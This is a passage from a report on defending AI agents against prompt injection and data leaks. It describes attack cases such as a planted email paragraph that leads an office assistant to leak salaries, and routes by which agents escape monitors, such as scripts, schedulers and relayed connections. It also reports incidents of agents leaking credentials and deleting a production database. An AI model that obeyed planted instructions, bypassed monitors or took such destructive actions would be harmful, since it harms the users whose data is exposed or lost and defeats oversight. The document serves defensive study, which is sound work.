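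OpenAI, which doubts AI firewalls, also argues that a defence can't rely only on filtering inputs and must limit the damage when manipulation succeeds. It says that most attacks it knows of against ChatGPT try to make the assistant send private information from a conversation to a third party, and that most of these fail because the model is trained to refuse. For the rest, a mechanism called Safe Url checks outgoing web requests for information from the conversation. If it finds any, it either blocks the request or asks the user to confirm it.

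OpenAI and Anthropic may be describing different defences, which could explain why OpenAI's scepticism seems to conflict with Anthropic's drop from 31.5% to 0.5%. OpenAI means a classifier that sits between the agent and the outside world, often without the context it needs, while Anthropic built both the model and its safeguards and can fit them closely together. Anthropic has published numbers and OpenAI has not, so the evidence that safeguards can work is stronger than the evidence that firewalls usually fail against developed attacks. But Anthropic also reported the 57.1% for Opus 4.6, so added safeguards can still leave a persistent attacker with better than even odds.

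Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". According to The Decoder, OpenAI calls firm security guarantees "challenging" but is optimistic that finding attacks early and responding quickly will reduce the real risk. OpenAI advises users to give agents specific instructions instead of asking them to review their email and do whatever is needed. Specific instructions also give a monitor something definite to compare the agent's actions with.

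David C makes a similar forecast in an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and Willison's advice to break up the "lethal trifecta" follows from that forecast.

These positions lead to different decisions about access. A company that trusts its filter might let the office assistant read outside email and payroll files in the same session. A company that shares OpenAI's or Willison's doubts would keep them in separate sessions, or have the manager approve anything the assistant sends out. It would still run the filter for the attacks it catches.

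## Monitors that follow data from source to destination

Information-flow control checks the labels on the data before the agent sends anything out, whereas a filter has to judge whether the supplier's email is an attack. Rewording the email does not change its label, and the same check applies to leaks that no attacker caused.

### Labels and how they combine

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) builds on the kind of label that the computer scientist Dorothy Denning described in 1976. Each piece of data gets a label when it enters the agent. One part of the label records whether the data is trusted, which usually means that no outsider could have written it. The other part lists the people who may read the data.

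If the agent produces *z* from *x* and *y*, then *z* takes their combined label:

label(*z*) = label(*x*) ⊔ label(*y*)

The symbol ⊔, called a join, stands for the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. The labels form a lattice, an ordered set in which any two members have a join. For example:

- trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted
- {Ann, Ben, Cal} ⊔ {Ben, Cal, Dee} = {Ben, Cal}

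One untrusted ingredient therefore makes the whole result untrusted, and only people who may read every ingredient may read the result.

At each sink, ordinary code compares the label with a policy. Kolluri and colleagues allow a message to go out if only trusted data influenced the decision to send it, or if every recipient is on the list of readers. The first condition lets users share confidential data on purpose. Under the second, a planted instruction can at most cause data to be sent to people who were already entitled to it.

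### The office assistant, call by call

Suppose the company labels the payroll file as trusted and readable only by the accounts manager and the finance director. It labels outside email as untrusted and readable by anyone. The monitor keeps one label for the assistant's whole context.

| Step | Context label afterwards | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| The manager makes her request | Trusted; anyone may read | No check needed |
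| The assistant reads the supplier's email | Untrusted; anyone may read | No check needed |
| It opens the payroll file | Untrusted; manager and finance director may read | No check needed |
| It emails the total to the finance director | Unchanged | Passes, because she may read payroll data |
| It replies to the supplier | Unchanged | Blocked, because the context is untrusted and the supplier may not read payroll data |

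In the run with the planted paragraph, the blocked reply contains every employee's salary. The monitor stops the leak without detecting that the paragraph is an injection. It would also stop the assistant from attaching the payroll file just to be helpful.

However, in the authorised run the reply says only that payment goes out on Friday, and the monitor blocks that too. The assistant wrote both replies with the payroll file in its context, so both carry the same label.

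### How labels spread

In an ordinary program, an analyst can often trace which inputs affect which outputs. The central difficulty with information-flow control for agents is that a language model can draw on anything in its context when it writes a sentence, so a cautious monitor has to treat each sentence as depending on all of it. Reading another source can make the context's label stricter but never looser. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that once a label has blocked a message, further reading cannot unblock it.

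Costa and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo, using a GPT-4o agent that faced no attacks. The agent completed about 84% of tasks without any policy, averaged over the benchmark's four settings. It completed about 42% with the policy enforced and one label for the whole conversation.

One remedy is to estimate which messages influenced a response and then generate the response again from those messages alone. Costa and colleagues describe this method, which comes from Siddiqui and colleagues. For the office assistant, the monitor would have the model rewrite the reply without the payroll file in its context. If the new reply is as good as the old one, it can go out under the looser label. The systems below mostly control what enters the context instead.

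### CaMeL: planning without reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides the work between two models. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes them as a planner that never sees what the tools return and a quarantined model that handles unsafe text but makes no decisions. The design implements Willison's "Dual LLM" pattern from 2023.

The office assistant would work roughly as follows:

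1. The planner reads only the manager's request and plans the calls.
2. The harness fetches the supplier's email and stores it in a variable. The planner can refer to the variable by name but cannot see its contents.
3. The harness stores the payroll file in the same way, and the quarantined model extracts the total into another variable.
4. The harness sends that total to the finance director.
5. It sends the supplier a reply that the planner wrote from the manager's request.

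The planted paragraph never reaches a model that can call tools. The payroll file never reaches the model that writes to the supplier, so the reply keeps a permissive label and passes the check. The supplier's address still needs care because it comes from an outside email. Costa and colleagues point out that mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, in which case the monitor could treat that field as trusted.

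But the plan can't depend on what the tools return. If the manager asked the assistant to look for a meeting request and add any meeting to her calendar, the planner would have to know in advance whether the email contained one. Costa and colleagues found that the right steps depend on the data in about 43% of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks, but in only 5% of its office tasks.

Attackers can also supply false data instead of instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that such attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 49.1% of the time against an undefended agent and 25.0% of the time against CaMeL's two-model design alone. In the attacks that still worked against this design, false markers in the text made the quarantined model misidentify where one value ended and the next began, so it extracted the wrong value.

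Adding rules about data flows lowered the attack success rate only to 23.1%. A stricter version that also tracked how data influenced the agent's choices stopped every attack. Separating roles therefore accounted for about half of the reduction in successful attacks, and the rest depended on which flows the policy covered.

### FIDES: hiding only what would tighten the label

FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, gives the planner more freedom. It hides a piece of data only if showing it would make the context's label more restrictive. In a list of bank transactions, for example, the planner might see the amounts and dates but not the descriptions, which an outsider can write.

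The planner can pass a hidden value to a tool without looking at it. It can also ask an isolated model with no tools a question about the value. If neither is enough, the planner can reveal the value, but the context then takes on the value's label and later calls are more restricted. In the calendar example, the isolated model could return only whether the email contains a meeting request. A yes-or-no answer reveals little and is too short to carry an instruction, so a policy may accept it where it would reject free text.

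The table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks that a GPT-4o agent completed without any attack:

| Setup | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| One label for the conversation, policy enforced | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, policy enforced | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovers some of the lost tasks but still completes far fewer than the agent with no policy. It does worse than the simple design on travel tasks, where many tools may run on untrusted text as long as nothing confidential leaves, so hiding data is unnecessary and hinders the agent. Some failures came from GPT-4o confusing variable names or making needless calls. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, so it should lose fewer tasks as models improve. Tasks that require the agent to act on instructions in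 an untrusted file will still fail because the policy is designed to block such actions.

Costa and colleagues tested security with one fixed attack. It succeeded 152 times against the undefended agent, 21 times against FIDES with its policy switched off, and never with the policy on. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successes with the policy on, but the researchers inspected and discounted them. Across all their tests, the discounted cases included attacks that changed only the text of an answer and actions that the policy permitted. The zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy, but some may still have done harm.

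*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) extends labelling by field. A coding agent may legitimately use an error log to find out which file failed, but it should not use the log to choose the tool or mark a change as approved. The system checks separately whether each field of a call, the call's effect and the decision to make the call have a legitimate source. In 400 test runs on code repositories, the agent safely completed 231 tasks, and no unauthorised field, effect or call got through.

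### APPA: finding a way forward after a block

Most of these systems refuse a call that fails the check. Kravchenko and colleagues' system, APPA, also looks for a permitted way to continue. It might tell the agent to complete a missing step first, remove sensitive details with an approved tool, or ask someone to authorise that exact call once.

It can also split off a temporary copy of the agent. The copy starts with the original's context and label, but anything the copy reads afterwards tightens only the copy's label. The office assistant could read the supplier's email and then start a copy, which would open the payroll file, email the total to the finance director and end. The original would not have seen the payroll data, so it could still reply to the supplier.

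Before the original gets an answer from its copy, it fixes the answer's form, such as a number within a range or a choice from a list. This leaves no room for a planted instruction. The copy can still return a false answer in the right form, and the company has to decide whether to trust that answer.

Before a call runs, APPA also checks it against the label the call would produce. This matters for tools that read and send data in a single step. If APPA checked only the context's existing label, such a tool could email a confidential file before the label reflected that the file had been read.

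Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models on two benchmarks. On Bench-Corp, which has 20 multi-step company tasks, agents with APPA completed 88–90% of the tasks and no attack succeeded. Comparison agents with the controls left open completed 90–92.5%, but attacks succeeded in 30–39.5% of their runs. On AgentThreatBench, agents with APPA completed 64–77% of tasks, and again no attack succeeded.

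When the researchers removed the suggested remedies from one agent, it completed 35.0% of the Bench-Corp tasks. Without the temporary copies, it completed 56.5%. The attack success rate stayed at zero in both cases, which suggests that these features help the agent complete tasks but that the security comes from the blocking. However, the tests used a fixed set of attacks, and the 1,320 protected runs repeated just 44 task designs.

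### FlowSeal: checking what the message reveals

In September 2026, Shim and colleagues published FlowSeal, the defence mentioned earlier, which handles label spreading differently. A separate language model compares outgoing text with protected records, so the agent can read those records and still write to outsiders.

The company registers its protected records and who may receive them. FlowSeal tracks which records the agent reads, and ordinary code looks up the recipient of each outgoing call. If the recipient is neither approved nor banned, the separate model classifies the message as "safe" or "blocked". It should pass the reply about Friday and block the one with the salaries. A one-word "yes" to a question about the payroll total would be much harder to catch, because the model does not receive the question.

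Shim and colleagues ran 105 scenarios three times each. In one attack, someone asks the agent to fill in its part of a shared document. An agent instructed to verify identity and consent leaked 52.2% of the private items, compared with 0.5% with FlowSeal. In the attack mentioned earlier, where the records an agent leaves alone reveal which ones are genuine, FlowSeal reduced the leak from 75.6% to 2.3%.

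Agents with FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the most useful rival defence. Each run cost about 11 cents, two cents more than with no defence, and took 37% longer.

FlowSeal did much worse in a separate test where the owner of the data would consent if asked, and the agent should then have passed the data on. With FlowSeal, the agent delivered only 32.7% of the items, compared with 61–86% with the other defences. Shim and colleagues attribute this to the agent asking for consent less often.

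Another experiment shows how much FlowSeal depends on its checking model. When the researchers replaced the model with a rule that blocked every message to an unknown recipient, the agent completed none of the harmless tasks. When they let all those messages through, the agent leaked 24.9% of the private items in the shared-document attack. FlowSeal thus avoids label spreading by again relying on a model that judges text, which can still make mistakes even though its job is narrower than an injection detector's.

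### Progent: rules on tool calls

A simpler approach limits which calls the agent can make, regardless of where the data came from. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) does this with rules about each tool's name and arguments. A language model drafts the rules from the user's request, and ordinary code blocks any call that matches none of them. For example, if the manager asked only which messages she could delete, the rules could let the assistant read her mail but not delete it.

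The agent may learn during the task that it needs another tool, so the model can propose new rules after each tool output. An injection could mislead it into proposing bad ones. Progent therefore compares the calls that the new policy *P′* would allow with those that the old policy *P* allows. It applies the change automatically only if

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

where *A* is the set of allowed calls. In other words, the new rules must not permit anything that the old ones forbade. Any expansion needs approval.

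On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time against an agent without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. In these tests, the researchers automatically approved every policy expansion to imitate a careless user. This disables Progent's formal guarantee, so the low rates depended largely on attacks failing to fool the model that drafts the rules. When a security-conscious person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no AgentDojo attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions.

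Progent would not stop the salary leak. The manager's request requires opening the payroll file and writing to the supplier, so the rules have to allow both. The reply with the salary list uses the same tool and recipient as the authorised reply. A rule could limit the wording of the message, but it could not check whether the figures came from the payroll file. Progent is better suited to attacks that need a new tool or a new recipient, such as forwarding the list to a stranger.

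### Tests with adapting attackers

An attacker gains little by rewording an injection if the check never reads it. Looking for a mislabeled source, a flow that the policy allows, or a user who approves requests carelessly would work better, so an adaptive test should let the attacker search for these.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences, including Progent, against adaptive attacks. A language model repeatedly revised each injection, with only its success rate as feedback. On a GPT-4o-mini agent, five of the defences stopped almost all of the fixed attacks, but the revised attacks succeeded more often against all of these except Progent. PIGuard, the text classifier from the earlier tests, stopped every fixed attack but let 28.0% of the revised ones succeed. Ma and colleagues conclude that defences that limit an agent's actions were among those that still gave protection,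 although many of the ten either remained insecure or stopped the agent from completing many of its tasks.

The search had a small budget, and the attacker did not know which defence was in place. Shi and colleagues gave their attacker more knowledge of Progent. In two of their three adaptive attacks, the attacker instructed the rule-drafting model to permit the attacker's tools, and every rule the model proposed was approved. They report that the attacks raised the success rate only marginally.

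The evidence for the other systems is weaker. The results for FIDES and APPA come from fixed attacks. Shim and colleagues designed their attacks to defeat earlier defences and did not adapt them to FlowSeal. The researchers suggest that an attacker could split a secret across several messages that each look harmless.

Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out of their tests because current leading models resisted its standard attacks without any defence. A low attack success rate for a new model on that benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the monitor works. The older results for FIDES and Progent are stronger evidence, because their agents often obeyed the attacks when undefended.

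### Who writes the labels and policies

These systems can follow a label exactly and still leak data if the label is wrong. To test FIDES, Costa and colleagues marked a type of field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but a company has no list of the attacks it will face. If the company marked a shared folder as trusted and forgot that suppliers could upload files to it, FIDES would show an injected file to the planner as if a colleague had written it.

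Policies can also have gaps. Kravchenko and colleagues compared APPA with two FIDES configurations they set up themselves, which let attacks succeed in 26–35% of runs on Bench-Corp. They acknowledge that the policies left out several of the benchmark's requirements, such as getting outside approval or sending something only once. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to whether APPA is better than FIDES, but it shows how little protection tracking gives when the policy is incomplete.

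A company with hundreds of tools would have to describe each one and keep the descriptions correct as the tools change. Progent shifts much of this work to a language model, but *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's firm guarantees depend on people writing correct and complete policies. APPA lets a company start with unlabelled tools. It treats their results as unknown and blocks any sensitive call that depends on an unknown result, unless an approved procedure can supply the label. The company still has to label the data that matters most.

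### Approvals

When a policy blocks a legitimate action, a person usually has to make an exception. Kolluri and colleagues argue that counting how often this happens is a fairer way to measure the policy's burden on users than counting lost tasks. An undefended agent completes more tasks in a benchmark because it doesn't have to ask permission, but in many real products it does. For instance, GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code can read on its own but needs the user's approval for other tool calls.

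If an agent must ask for approval before every consequential action, labels can show which approval requests are unnecessary. On AgentDojo, basic information-flow control cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the share of tasks completed. Kolluri and colleagues' agent, Prudentia, also takes the policy into account when planning. It needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES, and completed up to 9% more tasks when no approvals were available.

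The user gets fewer approval requests partly because they can approve data instead of actions. If an untrusted email lists ten tasks, for example, the user can approve the email once, and the agent can then do all ten without asking again.

This could be dangerous for the office assistant. If the manager approves the supplier's email without noticing the extra paragraph, the monitor relabels the whole email as trusted. The context is then trusted too, so the first condition for outgoing messages lets the salary list go to the supplier. Asking her to approve the finished reply would at least show her the salaries.

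Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals in runs without attacks and assumed that the user would grant them all. Their results show how often an agent would interrupt the user, but not how often the user would approve something harmful.

### Harm through permitted flows

A monitor can have correct labels and a complete policy and still allow some harm. In an example from Costa and colleagues, an email makes the isolated model produce an empty summary. The agent sends the summary to the right person and no confidential data leaks, but the user doesn't get the information she asked for.

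Scope violations without an attacker can also get through. Suppose the manager asks the assistant to explain a late payment to the supplier, and the assistant opens the payroll file and attaches it. The assistant has read nothing untrusted, so the message meets the first condition for outgoing messages and is sent. Costa and colleagues reason that disclosures in a trusted context can be assumed intentional. That is sensible if outsiders are the only danger, but they also note that models make mistakes even when all their data is trusted. Requiring both conditions would stop this leak, but an approval would then be needed whenever the manager does want to share something confidential with an outsider.

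In a third case, the recipient is entitled to the data. The manager asked the assistant to send the finance director the payroll total. If the assistant sends the whole file, it shares far more than the manager asked for, but every label check passes because the director may read payroll data.

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, test for excess data of this kind. AgentRaft is a tool for examining agents before release. It defines the over-exposed data as

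*D*_OE = (*D*_trans \ (*D*_nec ∪ *D*_int)) ∩ *D*_total.

Here *D*_total is everything the agent retrieved, *D*_trans is what it sent, *D*_int is what the user meant to share, and *D*_nec is anything else the task required. The backslash means "leaving out". In the payroll example, the individual salaries are the over-exposed data. The definition covers only data sent to someone other than the user, whether or not that person is entitled to read it.

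AgentRaft first maps which tools can pass data to which others. It then writes requests that should make the agent pass data along each path, and records what the agent sends. Three language models vote on whether the task needed each extra field. In a test on four purpose-built agents, AgentRaft reported problems on 319 paths, and human reviewers confirmed 295 of them. Lin and colleagues could not measure how many it missed overall.

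The researchers then ran five existing agents, including Claude Code and Codex, with the same model and the same simulated tools. Nobody attacked the agents. In 26.3% of the 11,009 runs that followed the intended path, the agent sent data that the user had not meant to share and the task did not need. The rate ranged from 11.7% for Claude Code to 33.6% for Codex. Since the model was the same, the difference probably comes from the harness, for example from how much retrieved text it passes on to the next tool. The researchers chose situations in which the agent had surplus data to leak, so the rates don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

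AgentRaft's definition is closer to that of a scope violation than a label check is, because it depends on the user's request. But Lin and colleagues chose which fields the user meant to share before writing each request, so AgentRaft's results could always be compared with a known answer. A monitor for the office assistant would have to infer those fields from the manager's own words. "Send this month's payroll total" is clear, but "send the finance director what she needs on payroll" could mean one number or the whole file.

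## Which of an agent's actions a monitor can see

A monitor can miss an action that never reaches it, even if its labels are correct and its policy is complete. Suppose the office assistant writes a script to add up the payroll, and the script opens its own internet connection. Progent or FIDES would check the assistant's request to run the script but not what the script then sent, because the script does not make a tool call.

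### Fifteen routes and eight placements

In November 2026, Toyoda and colleagues published guardscope, a method for auditing which of an agent's actions a control checks. They listed 15 routes by which a model's decision can take effect, such as a request to a tool server, a program the harness starts, or a task handed to a sub-agent. They also listed eight placements for a control, from no control to one in the operating system's kernel.

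Guardscope then works out what happens on each route under each placement. It counts an action as checked if the action passes a point where the control makes a decision, and as prevented if something outside the policy blocks it, such as a rule that cuts off direct network access. Any other action that takes effect has bypassed the control. The table leaves out outcomes that depend on how a company has set up its system.

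| Placement | Routes checked, out of 15 | What the control can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for tool servers on the network | 1 | Full content of the requests it relays |
| The same gateway, with direct network access blocked | 1 | The same |
| Gateway for all tool servers, with direct network access blocked | 3 | The same |
| Harness's own permission system | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session |
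| Permission system plus a gateway | 5 | Both of the above |
| Policy engine inside the agent's process | 5 | Values of the arguments |
| Kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses and process history |

A gateway checks only the tool traffic that the company routes through it, and controls inside the harness check only what the harness dispatches. Adding a gateway to the permission system gives the operator more content to inspect, but it doesn't let the operator monitor any more routes.

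Five routes bypass every placement above the kernel. A defender can turn them into questions about an agent:

- Does the agent's own process open files or connections directly?
- Can the agent use another program on the same machine that acts or passes data on for it?
- Can it leave a task with a scheduler that runs the task later?
- Can a program it starts keep running after the tool call has ended?
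- Can a tool server send requests back to the agent?

An office assistant that has only mail and file tools may lack most of these routes, while a coding agent that can run any command will probably have several.

The first question is less clear than the others. Toyoda and colleagues give Claude Code's built-in file tools as an example of this route, but according to Anthropic's documentation, those tools follow permission rules. The harness therefore checks the request to use them, even if it doesn't check each file operation that follows. The list may also be incomplete, since the researchers developed it in discussion with two AI models and did not prove that it covers everything.

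### What the test runs found

guardscope tests the analysis by replaying the same 15 actions under each placement, without a language model. It compares the control's log with a separate record of kernel events, because the log omits any action that the control never received.

Before each run, guardscope tries an action that the policy must refuse, and the run starts only if the control refuses it. This is a useful precaution. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* warns that the company's Agent Governance Toolkit allows every action if nobody has loaded a policy. A dashboard could still show the agent as "governed".

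Toyoda and colleagues used Microsoft's toolkit as the gateway. Seven of the 15 actions were tool calls. The other eight included writing files, starting programs, reading credentials and opening network connections directly.

On its own, the gateway checked only the tool calls sent over HTTP, the protocol that websites use. Blocking direct network access also stopped two of the other actions, and the kernel record confirmed this. When the researchers combined a gateway with the harness's permission system, the controls checked all seven tool calls. The other eight actions took effect unchecked.

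ActPlane, a kernel-level control, checked seven of those eight actions and killed one of them, an attempt to start a forbidden program. It missed all seven tool calls and one network message because it monitors only certain kernel events. The two setups combined would presumably have checked 14 of the 15 actions, but the researchers did not run them together.

The researchers report that the runs confirmed their analysis, but the evidence for the kernel is weaker than that suggests. They counted a kernel control as checking tool calls, but the only one they tested checked none. The figure of 13 routes is what a control could cover if it monitored every relevant event. ActPlane also failed to load on two of the three kernel versions they tried.

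The 15 actions used only four of the 15 routes. The results for the other 11 routes, including four of the five that bypass every monitor placed above the kernel, come from analysis. The gateway results were the same with two harnesses, which supports the claim that a monitor's placement determines its coverage.

Guardscope also doesn't measure whether a control decides correctly. Microsoft's documentation gives the example of a policy that allows an agent to read a database and post on Slack. The agent could read the customer list and post it to a public channel, and the toolkit would check and allow both steps, just as Progent would allow the salary leak.

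### How much coverage matters

In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared their kernel control with controls that check tool calls. They took 38 rules from real software projects, such as a rule to run the tests before saving a change to the project's history. They had an agent produce coding sessions that broke each rule in three ways: directly through a tool call, through a script, and through a harmless-looking file that triggered the forbidden action.

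The three tool-call controls, including FIDES, detected 34–40% of the violations, while ActPlane detected 77%. All the systems detected direct violations about equally well, but the tool-call controls detected almost none of the indirect ones, which were hidden in other files. Two-thirds of the violations were indirect by design, so the gap would probably be smaller for an agent that rarely runs scripts.

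When ActPlane detected a violation and told the agent which rule it had broken and what to do instead, the agent complied in 97.7% of cases. The agent complied in 31.4% of cases when ActPlane returned only a generic refusal, as many operating system controls do.

ActPlane also has trouble with actions inside remote services. In a test of 361 workplace tasks, the unprotected agent behaved unsafely in 106, and ActPlane prevented this in 78. The cases it missed included uploads and database changes made inside another service, as well as harmful messages and file contents. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. An assistant that works mostly through a company's mail service would depend heavily on checks of actions inside that service, which ActPlane lacks.

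A control's placement also affects how well it works when the agent's software has a fault. A permission check inside the harness usually runs with the same privileges as the code around it. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 446 published security advisories about the source code of OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer. They point out that such an agent has no internal boundary to contain a fault in one component. The advisories cover many kinds of fault, so their number does not show how often permission checks fail.

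### Joining content and coverage

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool meant to combine the content a gateway can read with the wider coverage of a kernel monitor. The tool captures the agent's exchanges with the model before encryption or after decryption, and records kernel events at the same time.

AgentSight uses three clues to link an event to a model response:

- The event comes from the agent's process or a program descended from it.
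- It happens within a short window, set at 100 to 500 milliseconds, after the response.
- It involves a file name, address or command that appears in the response.

A second language model then reviews the combined record. For the office assistant, the captured response would include the reply with everyone's salaries, so the reviewing model would have the content that kernel records lack. It would still have to judge whether the manager had authorised the reply.

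In one test, a coding agent followed planted instructions to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 recorded events to 37, and the reviewing model identified the attack. The AgentSight paper reports no true-positive or false-positive rate, so this case shows only that the method can work. The review runs separately from the agent, so it produces alerts rather than checking each action before it runs.

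AgentSight made three coding tasks take 0.4% to 4.9% longer, or 2.9% on average. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured similar slowdowns but identified a gap in AgentSight's coverage. If a scheduler runs the agent's script an hour later, the new program does not descend from the agent and the time window has passed, so AgentSight cannot link the program to the agent.

AgentLoupe instead labels each file the agent writes with the model exchange that led to it. A program that later opens the file inherits the label. In two staged cases, the researchers used these labels to trace a delayed action back to its origin. AgentLoupe added 4.5–8.0% to the time for three tasks, compared with 1.7–4.5% for AgentSight in the same test. Bao and colleagues have not measured how often the labels link unrelated events or miss real connections.

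*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tracks files and processes in a similar way, with 0.2–3.5% overhead, but does not capture the model's text. The tool can show that a later program used a file the agent wrote, but not why the agent wrote it.

### One checked exit for network traffic

A company can also reduce the number of routes it has to monitor by blocking direct connections and forcing all network traffic through a proxy, a program that relays requests and can refuse them. A script that bypasses the gateway would still need the proxy to send anything out.

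*AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a defence that makes coding agents use a proxy, which can check the full web address and content of each request. In the kernel's records, installing a software package and sending data to an attacker can both look like an encrypted connection to some address. The defence leaves connections within the same machine open on the grounds that they can't take data out. A company relying on it should check that no local program can relay data around the proxy.

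Controls on outbound network traffic can help when there is no planted instruction for a text filter to find. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. The prompt mixed routine setup steps with a request to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, a defence based on the user's intent had little basis for flagging it. Blocking the outside address would have stopped the transfer regardless of who wrote the request.

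An approved address can also receive stolen data. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, must contact Anthropic's servers, so its proxy allowed that traffic. An outside researcher showed that a planted file could make Claude upload the user's files to an attacker's account on those servers. Anthropic now has a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own access token. The weakness resembles EchoLeak, in which an approved Microsoft service passed data on to an attacker.

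*Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) describes a system for testing coding agents. The system has the same limitation, because its proxy can check where a connection goes but not what it carries. According to the paper, some model providers run web search or code on their own servers, and this traffic never reaches the customer's proxy. The system blocks these tools by default.

Some products filter network traffic from only part of the agent. GitHub says the firewall for its Copilot cloud agent covers programs that the agent starts through its command-line tool, but not separate tool servers or setup steps. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code, which is off by default, covers only shell commands. Its list of allowed sites does not limit the agent's built-in tool for fetching web pages, and its proxy does not inspect encrypted content by default. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating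 Systems* (2026), only some agents have even basic network filtering.

Isolating an agent can also hide it from other monitors. Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Companies' security software could not inspect what happened inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

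A forced exit would not stop the office assistant from sending the salary list to the supplier. The reply goes through the company's own mail server, which the exit must allow for the assistant to send any mail. To stop the leak, the proxy would have to read the message and determine whether the supplier is allowed to see its contents.

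## Whether detection comes in time

Suppose a monitor can read the office assistant's reply to the supplier and correctly recognises the salary list as a leak. The company still has to stop the email before it leaves. Detection prevents harm only if

*d* + *s* < *e*.

Here *d* is the time from the agent's tool call until the monitor flags the action, *s* is the time from the flag until someone or something halts the action, and *e* is the time from the tool call until the action takes effect.

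Monitoring can prevent harm by triggering either automated safeguards or human review, according to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The time it takes to stop an agent varies greatly between the two, because an automated safeguard can act in milliseconds, while human review may be delayed if the reviewer is asleep.

### The office assistant against the clock

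Assume that an email leaves the company two seconds after the harness runs the call.

If an inline check that takes 0.1 seconds blocks the call, the two seconds never begin. A check that took a minute would be slower but just as safe. An inline check therefore meets the timing condition however long it takes, provided that the call passes through it and it classifies the call correctly.

Now suppose the monitor only raises an alert. It flags the email after one second, a member of the security team opens the alert ten minutes later, and she takes another two minutes to understand it and act. She is about 12 minutes too late. A faster detector would not help, because her response alone takes far longer than two seconds.

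A late alert can still limit the damage when the harm happens gradually. If the assistant were sending the supplier one employee's salary every minute, the same alert would stop it after about 12 salaries.

A monitor can also gain time by flagging an earlier step. It might send an alert when the assistant opens the payroll file after reading outside mail, perhaps 20 seconds before the reply, which is long enough for an automated stop. But the authorised run contains the same two steps, so the monitor would interrupt that run as well.

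### What an operator can undo

Once the salary list reaches the supplier, a copy is on a server the company doesn't control. The company can ask the supplier to delete it, but it can't make anyone forget the figures, and it may never learn who else received them. Passwords and access keys are a partial exception, since their owner can cancel them. Cancelling them makes the stolen copy useless from then on, but doesn't undo what the thief has already done with it.

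A deletion destroys only one copy, so the operator can restore the data if another copy exists where the agent can't reach it. Detection can then come after the deletion, as long as it comes before the last copy disappears.

In April 2026, an AI agent at the company PocketOS took nine seconds to delete the company's production database, which held the live data for its service. There was no attacker, so an injection detector would have found nothing, and almost any alert to a person would have come too late to stop the deletion. PocketOS later recovered the data, and the company hosting the database added a 48-hour period for undoing deletions. This gives people more time to notice a mistake, although the service may be down until someone restores the data.

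### How fast the checks are

An inline check delays every call it inspects, so its speed limits how much an operator can check without slowing the agent too much. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) reports average response times of 0.42 seconds for a judge running on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.97 seconds for one running on GPT-4o. Both models are now old, and the two figures come from different tests.

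In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) timed seven systems, including their own, that check an agent's proposed actions. The table shows each system's average results over four benchmarks and the calculated total delay for a task with 200 checked tool calls.

| System | Time per check | Delay over 200 calls |
|---|---|---|
| DreamGuard | 0.025 seconds | 5 seconds |
| TRACES | 0.08 seconds | 16 seconds |
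| PolicyGuard | 0.09 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.22 seconds | 45 seconds |
| AgentDoG 1.5 | 1.1 seconds | 3.6 minutes |
| GuardAgent | 6.3 seconds | 21 minutes |
| SafePred | 10.6 seconds | 35 minutes |

The two slowest systems have a language model reason about each action. If each call takes the agent ten seconds without a guard, the whole task takes about 33 minutes. GuardAgent would make the task more than 60% longer, while DreamGuard would add five seconds in total, which users would be unlikely to notice.

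An operator can avoid most of the delay by reserving the slow check for calls that send, delete or change something. If only ten of the 200 calls do so, GuardAgent adds about a minute. This works only if somebody identifies those calls correctly in advance.

In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) warn that delays also build up when a company chains several checks together. Their commercial guardrail uses a small model with a separate add-on for each kind of risk, and they describe its delay as low enough for real-time use. Running checks in parallel also reduces the delay, because the agent waits only for the slowest one. But using a small model to gain speed reduces accuracy.

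### Stepping in before the harmful action

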